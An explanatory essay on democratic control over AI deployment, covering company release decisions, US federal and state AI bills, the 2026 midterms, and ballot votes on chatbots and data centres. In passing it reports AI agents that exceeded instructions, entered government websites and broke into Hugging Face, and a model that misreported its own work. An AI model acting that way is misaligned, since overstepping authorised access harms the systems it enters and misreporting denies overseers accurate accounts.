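# Democratic input into AI deployment, and the objection that elected representatives would cede decisions to supranational bodies

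## Who decides on AI deployment today

Democratic input into AI deployment is any way that members of the public influence how AI systems come into use, from advisory surveys to votes that companies must obey. Deployment includes decisions about when to release a system, who gets access, what they may do with it and when to withdraw it. A handful of companies make nearly all of these decisions for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time.

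In an interview aired on CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making such decisions. When the interviewer, Anderson Cooper, asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one," as Rogelberg reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* (2025). He said this discomfort was one reason he had long argued for regulation. In an essay two months later, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments.

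In *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, Bolt (2026) argues against putting technology to a vote. The usual argument for this view is that companies build products, customers decide whether they are worth the price, and the state bans things like poisons or child labour. Steven Boykey Sidley sets out this argument in the *Daily Maverick* but thinks it fails for AI. He argues that an inspector can find and measure a poison, but nobody can trace a shift in someone's opinions back to the chatbot that influenced them.

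### Five decisions and who takes them

In late September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (AFP, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within the scope of its instructions and in telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes a delay rather than a cancellation, but on either account OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard for release and made the decision.

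A company can also limit who can use a model. Anthropic did this in spring 2026 with Mythos, because it feared what hackers would do with a model so good at finding weaknesses in software. Fortune (2026) described the restriction as voluntary.

Companies also largely decide which uses of their AI to permit. Each writes its own terms and enforces them by cutting off users who break them. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic had detected and shut down an operation in which hackers it believed were backed by China used Claude to spy on foreign governments and companies. Criminal law also applies, but mostly to the user.

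OpenAI decides how soon to train its next, stronger model. A week before the Astra announcement, it paused training of its most advanced models, and it will also decide when to resume. The pause came just after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," Altman said on television (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

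How a company releases a model partly determines whether anyone can withdraw it later. A company can quickly switch off a model it runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies.

Before any outsider sees a model, the company decides whether to use it internally, a step this list can obscure. Many of the known security incidents of 2026 involved internal OpenAI models that the company never planned to release, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026). A rule that applied only on release day would not have covered these models.

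### What the law asks of the companies

Inside a company, executives decide whether to deploy a model, and a board of directors oversees them. Directors of American companies owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, a legal form in which directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike that balance, so a member of the public who objects to a model's release cannot sue on this ground.

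AI developers have few legal duties to governments in the United States and somewhat more elsewhere. In *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, CBS noted that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. A year later, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that several bills were circulating, with no consensus on which ideas would survive. States have moved faster, and Rogelberg counted 38 that adopted transparency or safety measures in 2025. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, but they do not need the state's permission to release a model.

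Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine those who refuse. These rules apply only to the European market.

The US government has voluntary arrangements instead. Concern over Mythos led to an executive order, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for up to 90 days of access to a model before release, and technology companies pushed to shorten that period, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the head of the National Security Agency to determine which models count as "covered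 frontier models", with the help of a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they share the model with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in the section setting out these arrangements authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. In August the White House said it had no plans to publish the resulting framework, according to Forlini (2026), so voters cannot read the terms on which their government examines these models.

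On 29 September, Trump, OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a second arrangement, a one-page accord. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed. It sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Eastland wrote in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that it "carries no legal weight".

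Two pending bills show what a legal duty could look like. One, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

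The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Broadband Breakfast pointed out in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) that the bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing, and that the breach began in a test with a model OpenAI had not released.

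### The complaint about self-regulation

In September 2026 Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower development. He wanted every frontier company to have outside evaluators with employee-like access, common rules for laboratories in democratic countries, and coordination with China. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, responded favourably.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei means what he writes and agrees that commercial incentives push companies into a race to the bottom. His objection concerns who would be in charge. Amodei had cited bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff, as a precedent for his evaluators. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it on threat of heavy fines, whereas nobody requires Anthropic to keep its evaluators.

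Karpf also worries about evaluators' pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. In his view, evaluators who earn similar sums from the same funders are hardly independent, and those who earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

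Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official who oversaw the organisation's recommendation on AI ethics, welcomes the call to slow down but argues that companies that profit from a product should not be the only ones deciding how much risk a society accepts. She also warns that competitors who agree to hold back production may violate American antitrust law.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, raised the opposite suspicion in 2025, accusing Anthropic of frightening legislators into rules that would drive out freely available models. He and Karpf want very different things, but both think Anthropic's proposals suit Anthropic's interests.

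The Astra decision is evidence against the harshest version of the complaint, since OpenAI held back a flagship product the day before its developer conference. But Karpf's point about enforcement remains, because no federal testing rule would have prevented the release if OpenAI had judged the same test results acceptable.

### Being heard, having influence, having authority

Amodei's essay also said that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology. That phrase, like "democratic input", can mean three different things.

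People are *heard* when a company or ministry asks for their views and takes note of the answers but need not act on them. In Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Garrison Lovely places company consultations at this level, including one in which about 1,000 Americans commented on the principles that guide Claude. Lovely calls these consultations little more than dressed-up "market research" because the company decides whether and how to use the results.

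People have *influence* over a decision if it would have been different had they wanted something else. This is much harder to establish. Before the September accord, a Quinnipiac University poll found that more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. Trump, who had dismissed doomsday fears as "a hoax", then endorsed outside auditors. Eastland plausibly treats the change as a sign of how politically charged AI had become before the November elections. But the agents' break-ins happened in the same months, and the industry itself was asking for outside assessors, so it is hard to tell how much voters caused the change.

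People have *authority* when they, or a body that answers to them, make the decision and the company has to comply. California's reporting duties give people this authority, but only over a narrow question. The June executive order expressly claims no such authority over release.

Lovely's deeper objection is that companies invite comment on how an AI system should behave but never on whether to build it. Sidley would like a vote on that question, though he admits he has no idea what to put on the ballot.

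### From voters to international bodies

Voters seldom decide technical matters directly and instead delegate that authority. They elect representatives, who pass laws and, in parliamentary systems, also choose the government. Americans elect their president separately. The government negotiates treaties and sends delegates to international bodies. A treaty normally binds a state only after the state ratifies it, or formally accepts it, often following a vote in parliament.

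Each of these delegations can be reversed in some way. Voters can vote out a representative, a parliament can bring down a government or refuse to fund it, and a government can recall its delegate or leave the organisation. A voter who dislikes one of the organisation's decisions has to act through their representative, then the parliament, then the government and its delegate.

Amodei is among those who would give more than one government a role. When CBS asked him in September 2026 whether he would hand the technology over to the government, he replied that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred oversight, or some "joint governance", by a combination of democratically elected governments, and thought this would take years to build.

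Much depends on what kind of body those governments build. In an *intergovernmental* body, each state is normally bound only by what it has accepted. NATO, for example, decides by consensus, so any member that objects can stop a decision. A *supranational* body can bind a member state even when that state's government voted against the decision. The European Union works this way in many fields. For example, it requires new phones sold there to charge through a USB-C port. Governments can adopt a rule of this type, together with the elected European Parliament, if 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population agree.

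Sovereignty is a state's final authority over the rules that apply in its territory. The sovereignty objection holds that voters elect representatives to exercise that authority, not give it away, and that a supranational body for AI could impose rules that their own government opposed. Voters could not remove the body's officials or the other governments behind it, so they would lose the control over AI that elections give them.

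## Elections and legislatures

In the United States, a voter's concern about AI has to pass through six steps before a company must act on it. The concern becomes a political issue, candidates take it up, the winners write a bill, Congress passes it, a regulator turns the statute into detailed rules, and officials enforce them. By December 2026, frontier AI had reached the third step in Congress, where several bills were pending, and some states already had laws.

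### From issue to candidate

AI was an issue in the midterm elections of November 2026, when Americans elected a new House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two subjects. Many people object to data centres, the large computing sites that AI runs on, because of the electricity and water they use, and their votes on that issue don't show when they think OpenAI should release a model.

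Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates, spent heavily on the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation. It had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter oversight. Its committee Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First's spending at more than $63 million and Leading the Future's at $54 million or more.

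Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 congressional candidates won, with two races still uncalled, compared with ten of Public First's 17. These rates are a weak measure of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Individual races are more informative. The figures below come from NDTV Profit; Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*; and UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

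| Candidate | Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, architect of New York's AI law | House primary, New York | $15 million for him (Public First), $8 million against (Leading the Future) | Lost |
| Scott Wiener, architect of California's AI law | House, California | $3 million from Public First to a committee supporting him | Won |
| Valerie Foushee, co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission | House primary, North Carolina | Over $1.6 million for her (Public First) | Won |
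| Darline Graham, Republican | Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for her from two pro-industry committees | Lost |
| Byron Donalds, Republican | Governor, Florida | Over $2 million for him (Leading the Future) | Won, but came out for state AI rules that the group's funders oppose |

Bores blamed AI "oligarchs" for his defeat, but the super PAC on his side spent almost twice as much as theirs. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned donation of another $25 million to the winning side.

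Graham lost a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. Democrats won almost everywhere that night, including in Texas, where Elon Musk had spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans. A swing that large would have hurt Graham with or without AI money, so voters' anger at AI companies may not explain his loss.

A politician may still drop a concern after winning as the candidate who backed it, because neither donors nor voters can hold a politician to a position. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's top beneficiaries, called for "federal guardrails" once elected.

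### From bill to statute

Congress has yet to pass a law on frontier AI. A House bill goes first to the committees that cover its subject, and it goes no further if their chairs never take it up. This is a serious obstacle for AI bills because AI touches so many subjects. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it up because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but by mid-September none had reached a vote of the full House. The rules for the most powerful models, now called the FRONTIER Act, went to a different committee, where Obernolte, who called it "a frustratingly slow process," was hoping for a hearing in November.

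In the Senate, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate bill. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), it would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and senators debated letting the commerce secretary ask for proof. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that the parties did not yet agree on the bill and that no committee would act before the election.

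A new Congress meets in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a presidential veto requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Trump has dismissed calls to slow AI down as "negative forces".

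Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a single committee on AI, pointing out that the working group his party had formed three years earlier had achieved little. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House committee chairs are lobbying against a similar idea because they would lose jurisdiction. Cruz, whose committee now handles much of the subject, said the Senate plan "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

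### From statute to enforcement

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows what the last two steps could look like. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does. Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a developer would also need a licensed private body, called an independent verification organization, to judge whether its precautions are good enough.

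The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by helping someone make or release a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

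The law would leave the details to a new under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the companies' plans and rules for licensing the verifiers. The under secretary could later raise the thresholds that determine which companies and models the law covers, but could not lower them. Being unable to lower them is a weakness, because better training methods could let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

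Presidents can weaken a regulator or refuse to create one. Congress has never formally authorised the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, rebranded it from the AI Safety Institute without needing a new law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI in general, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026).

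For emergencies, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order takes effect when the company receives it and lasts up to 45 days.
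2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days from that request to hold it and decide.
3. The secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it after making a new finding of imminent risk.
4. The company can challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington, but must obey it in the meantime unless the court intervenes.

A company that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who wilfully violated one could go to prison for up to ten years. These powers would also cover models that a company uses only internally. But the secretary would be allowed, not required, to issue an order. The president appoints the secretary, so even at the last step voters would depend on an official they can remove only by voting out the president.

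### Anthropic's rival draft

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly circulating its own bill in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government could do nothing about a model likely to kill only a few people. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, which have the same numerical thresholds.

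The larger difference is who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge for a suspension, and no other agency or official could order one, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The draft also covers fewer dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control.

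Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposed bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He said someone who takes safety seriously might still want weaker emergency powers, because a president who disliked a particular company could easily abuse them. Anthropic has reason to worry about this. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and in June export controls forced it to halt access to two models for nearly three weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks the company fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government too weak to enforce rules against anyone. Court review would protect Anthropic from a vindictive president, but it would also slow the government's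 response in the emergencies these powers are meant for.

Anthropic's draft bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In 2025 the company lobbied Congress against a bill to stop states from regulating AI (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*), and in June 2026 it wrote that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". These positions are consistent only if Anthropic's own bill counts as a strong federal law. The Next Web reported that, after the criticism, the company said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

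### State laws and the fight to override them

California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a safety incident. It also protects employees who raise concerns, and violations can lead to fines, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*. New York passed the RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, and Illinois passed SB 315. Amodei (2026) describes all three as transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

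Congress can cancel state laws by passing a federal law that takes their place, which lawyers call preemption. Its supporters have tried several times:

- **July 2025:** The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- **Later that year:** An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
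- **December 2025:** Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- **June 2026:** The Great American AI Act draft included a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop models.
- **July 2026:** The FRONTIER Act narrowed this to new obligations on developers in three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Its section on state laws sets no end date.

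On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published a summary of a new version. Under that version, states could demand more of companies than federal law does, but not less, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

The industry's best argument for federal preemption is that companies operate nationally and state laws can conflict. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, gives the example of laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. His association also estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster businesses would adopt AI.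 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, replies that states are acting because Congress has not. He said of a proposed freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

The administration has pressured states even without a federal statute. Fiefia's own bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a Utah House committee unanimously, but the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the state Senate's majority leader, and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency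 Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Four weaknesses

**One vote covers many issues.** Someone who voted for a Democrat in November may have cared about AI, prices or Trump, and the winner can interpret the result however they like. Primaries help a little, because candidates from the same party agree on most other things and AI can stand out. Politicians may also change their positions before voters punish them. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress will now fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI money. Even so, legislators cannot infer from a general worry about AI whether a judge or the commerce secretary should be able to halt a model.

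Legislatures are slow. Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. Amodei thinks AI could go from a toy to what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the years Congress can take to pass a law.

In February 2026, Amodei was asked about Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values Anthropic wants its AI to have. He said it could one day include input from representative governments, but added, "I wouldn't do this today because the legislative process is so slow," according to Obsolete. Garrison Lovely objects there that Amodei expects extremely powerful AI as soon as 2027, so on Amodei's own timeline the public's representatives would have a say only after the important decisions had been made.

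Amodei's point is reasonable for a document that Anthropic may want to revise often. It is a much weaker reason to keep legislatures away from deployment, and he does not use it that way. In his June essay, he asks Congress for an equivalent of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block or reverse the release of models that fail safety tests. A legislature needs to grant this power only once, and officials can then use it quickly.

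Passing the first law is still slow. Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act's July text in January 2027, the first company safety plans would not be due until January 2028. The advocacy group Irreplaceable wants to slow AI down instead. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that halting frontier development would give Congress time to write good laws. But Congress also lacks agreement between the parties, which is why Cruz and Klobuchar stalled.

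**Legislators lack expertise.** Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI, but few of his colleagues do. The usual solution is for legislators to set goals and let specialists work out how to meet them. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing outside verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law.

The verifiers would have to make political as well as technical judgements. Under the bill, a company's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An engineer can estimate the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk to accept for faster medical research is a political judgement. The bill would leave much of that judgement to private organisations, although an official would license them and could revoke their licences.

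**Companies lobby legislators.** Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones. Lobbying to block a law is also easier than lobbying to pass one, because opponents can stop a bill at any step of the legislative process.

Companies do not always get their way, partly because they want different things. Anthropic and Leading the Future's donors spent millions against each other, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 after Schruers's association asked him to veto it. But tech money largely funds both big networks, and both promote AI. Voters who want companies to stop building more powerful models have much smaller groups on their side, such as Irreplaceable, whose campaign has a seven-figure budget.

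### Compulsion and removal

Elections have two advantages over a survey or a company consultation. First, the winners can force a company to act. The clearest recent example is the June suspension of Anthropic's models. Access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the restrictions, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The government used existing powers over exports, so it can sometimes stop a model without a law on frontier AI. But voters had little say in how it used those powers, because Congress had never set out when a model is too dangerous to deploy.

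The second advantage is that voters can remove legislators who make these decisions, which they cannot do with Altman or Amodei. Four months after the White House letter about his bill, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. AI may not have been the reason he won, but he will be in the Utah Senate in 2027 and plans to introduce the bill again.

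Removing elected officials also makes their decisions easier to reverse, whichever side wins. Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI soon after returning to office, and his successor could rescind Trump's. A statute would be harder to undo, because repealing it would require another bill to get through the House and Senate and past the president.

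## Referendums, opinion polls and public consultations

In an election, voters weigh AI against everything else they care about. Referendums, opinion polls and public consultations let people give their views on AI alone. Of these, only a referendum can bind a government, and some referendums are advisory.

In a referendum, people vote on a decision instead of on who should make it. Officials can put the question to voters, or citizens can force a vote on a law that officials have already passed. In a ballot initiative, citizens write the law and collect signatures to get it on the ballot. Some countries require a referendum before they join certain international bodies.

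### How Californians can pass a law

Ballot initiatives matter for AI largely because California, home to most of the biggest AI companies, allows them. Anyone there can draft a law. The state's attorney general writes its title and summary, and supporters then have six months to collect signatures. An ordinary law needs signatures equal to 5 per cent of the votes in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment needs 8 per cent. For November 2026, those thresholds were 546,651 and 874,641 signatures (California Secretary of State, 2026).

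Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI's New Test on California's Direct Democracy*, count 2,152 initiatives proposed in California since 1911. Of these, 19 per cent collected enough signatures, and voters approved 35 per cent of those that reached the ballot, so about one in 15 became law.

A measure passes with a simple majority and takes effect five days after the state files the official result. If two measures on the same ballot conflict, the one with more "yes" votes prevails. According to the text in Justia's *California Constitution*, the legislature cannot amend or repeal a law passed this way without asking voters again, unless the law allows it. This keeps legislators from overriding a result they dislike, but it makes mistakes hard to fix, a serious drawback for rules about a technology that changes every few months.

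### Measures that never reached the ballot

In October 2025, Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California ballot initiative to restrict children's use of chatbots, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill. OpenAI responded in December with a rival measure that largely repeated existing law. Under the terms of both measures, the one with more votes would win, so a weak measure could have cancelled a strict one that voters also approved. Critics accused OpenAI of trying to block stronger protections, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026).

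The two sides merged their measures in January 2026. The joint version would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, undergo independent safety audits and stop advertising to children. It dropped Common Sense's proposal to keep minors away from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

Other child safety advocates objected to the deal. John Bennett, of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, said later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which could prevent the state from responding to new dangers. His group also warned that the measure defined "severe harms" too narrowly to cover emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

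Californians did not vote on Adam's Law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026. The law makes chatbot companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harmful output. The threat of a public vote may have helped it pass, because California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election, so they can use one to bargain with legislators. Forlini (2026), in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic also took part in the discussions, and that Anthropic negotiated an exemption because it does not allow users under 18.

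Two other proposals, from Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no campaign experience, came closer to addressing deployment. He wanted state watchdogs to check that AI companies kept their commitments, including commitments to release advanced models securely. OpenAI asked California's political ethics commission to investigate his connections after it emerged that his stepsister worked at Anthropic. Oldham called this a coincidence, and Anthropic said it opposed the measures too. He withdrew them, citing "threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI", according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). He had never planned a serious campaign, so the measures would almost certainly have failed anyway.

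In the end, California's statewide ballot in November 2026 had 14 measures, and none was about AI.

### Votes on data centres

Americans have voted on AI mainly by voting on data centres. In June 2026 Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, became the first American city to ban them by public vote. The ban passed by 10,321 votes to 1,362, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*.

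The city council wrote the question, which asked voters whether to prohibit data centres "to protect air quality, drinking water resources and public health" and to prevent effects on electricity and water rates (City of Monterey Park, *A Resolution Calling a Special Election on June 2, 2026*, 2026). The wording included the arguments for a ban but not the roughly $5 million a year in tax revenue that one proposed data centre would have brought. Since 88 per cent voted in favour, a neutral question would surely have passed too, but the wording could affect the result of a closer vote.

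Governing notes that the council had already banned data centres by ordinance. The vote meant that a future council could not lift the ban without asking residents again.

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other trackers counted 45 or 47 measures but also found only one result that favoured the industry. Citizens rather than officials initiated more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

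The votes in the table differed widely in the questions put to voters and in what the outcome could change. The results come from Fox Business, WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026), Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* and Freedom Bunker's *Out Of 45 Data Center Votes Across America, Exactly One Went The* (2026), which summarises reporting by Fortune. The Ohio and North Dakota figures are unofficial.

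| Place | Question | Effect of the vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California | Ban all data centres? | Binding until voters end it | 88% yes |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Require voters' approval for large tax districts that fund development? | Binding | 66% yes |
| Piqua, Ohio | Ban data centres above 25 megawatts? | Amends the city charter | 67% yes |
| Grove City, Ohio | Require a citywide vote on very large developments? | Amends the city charter | 55% yes |
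| Wilmington, Ohio | Keep four zoning changes next to a proposed data centre? | Can reverse the council's decision | At least 79% no on each |
| Monroeville, Ohio | Allow data centres? | Advisory only | 87% no |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require independent reviews and hearings for large industrial projects? | Would have amended the town charter | About 75% no |

Piqua's voters also removed three city commissioners, including the mayor and vice mayor, who had approved a data centre for Meta.

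Officials can still keep a question off the ballot. In Marana, Arizona, the town clerk rejected about 2,800 signatures because the petitions left out legal descriptions of the land. A Missouri judge ruled that residents of Independence could not force a vote on tax incentives for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed a data centre ordinance rather than let residents vote on it, and the mayor noted that the council could pass it again at its next meeting.

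Officials can also change what citizens proposed. Michael Swartz, who organised the Harwood petition, said the text on the ballot differed significantly from the one his group had submitted. Harwood's vote is weak evidence that the town wanted its data centre, because the measure was about how to review large projects and construction had begun more than a year earlier.

Even a binding ban often comes too late to stop a particular project, because state law may protect developers who already have approval. WVXU expects most of Ohio's permitted projects to go ahead.

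These votes have little effect on deployment. Piqua can keep a large data centre out, but Meta can build elsewhere, and people in Piqua will still encounter whatever models Meta releases. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that campaigners want a statewide ban on Ohio's ballot in 2027. A ban would have more effect on how much computing power companies can build, but it would not give Ohioans a say over which models they train or release.

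### A vote on superintelligence

In Obsolete, Garrison Lovely suggests a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum" on whether to allow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors. He asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. In his view, AI executives have risked everyone's lives without asking, and no public would agree to a technology designed to replace its labour.

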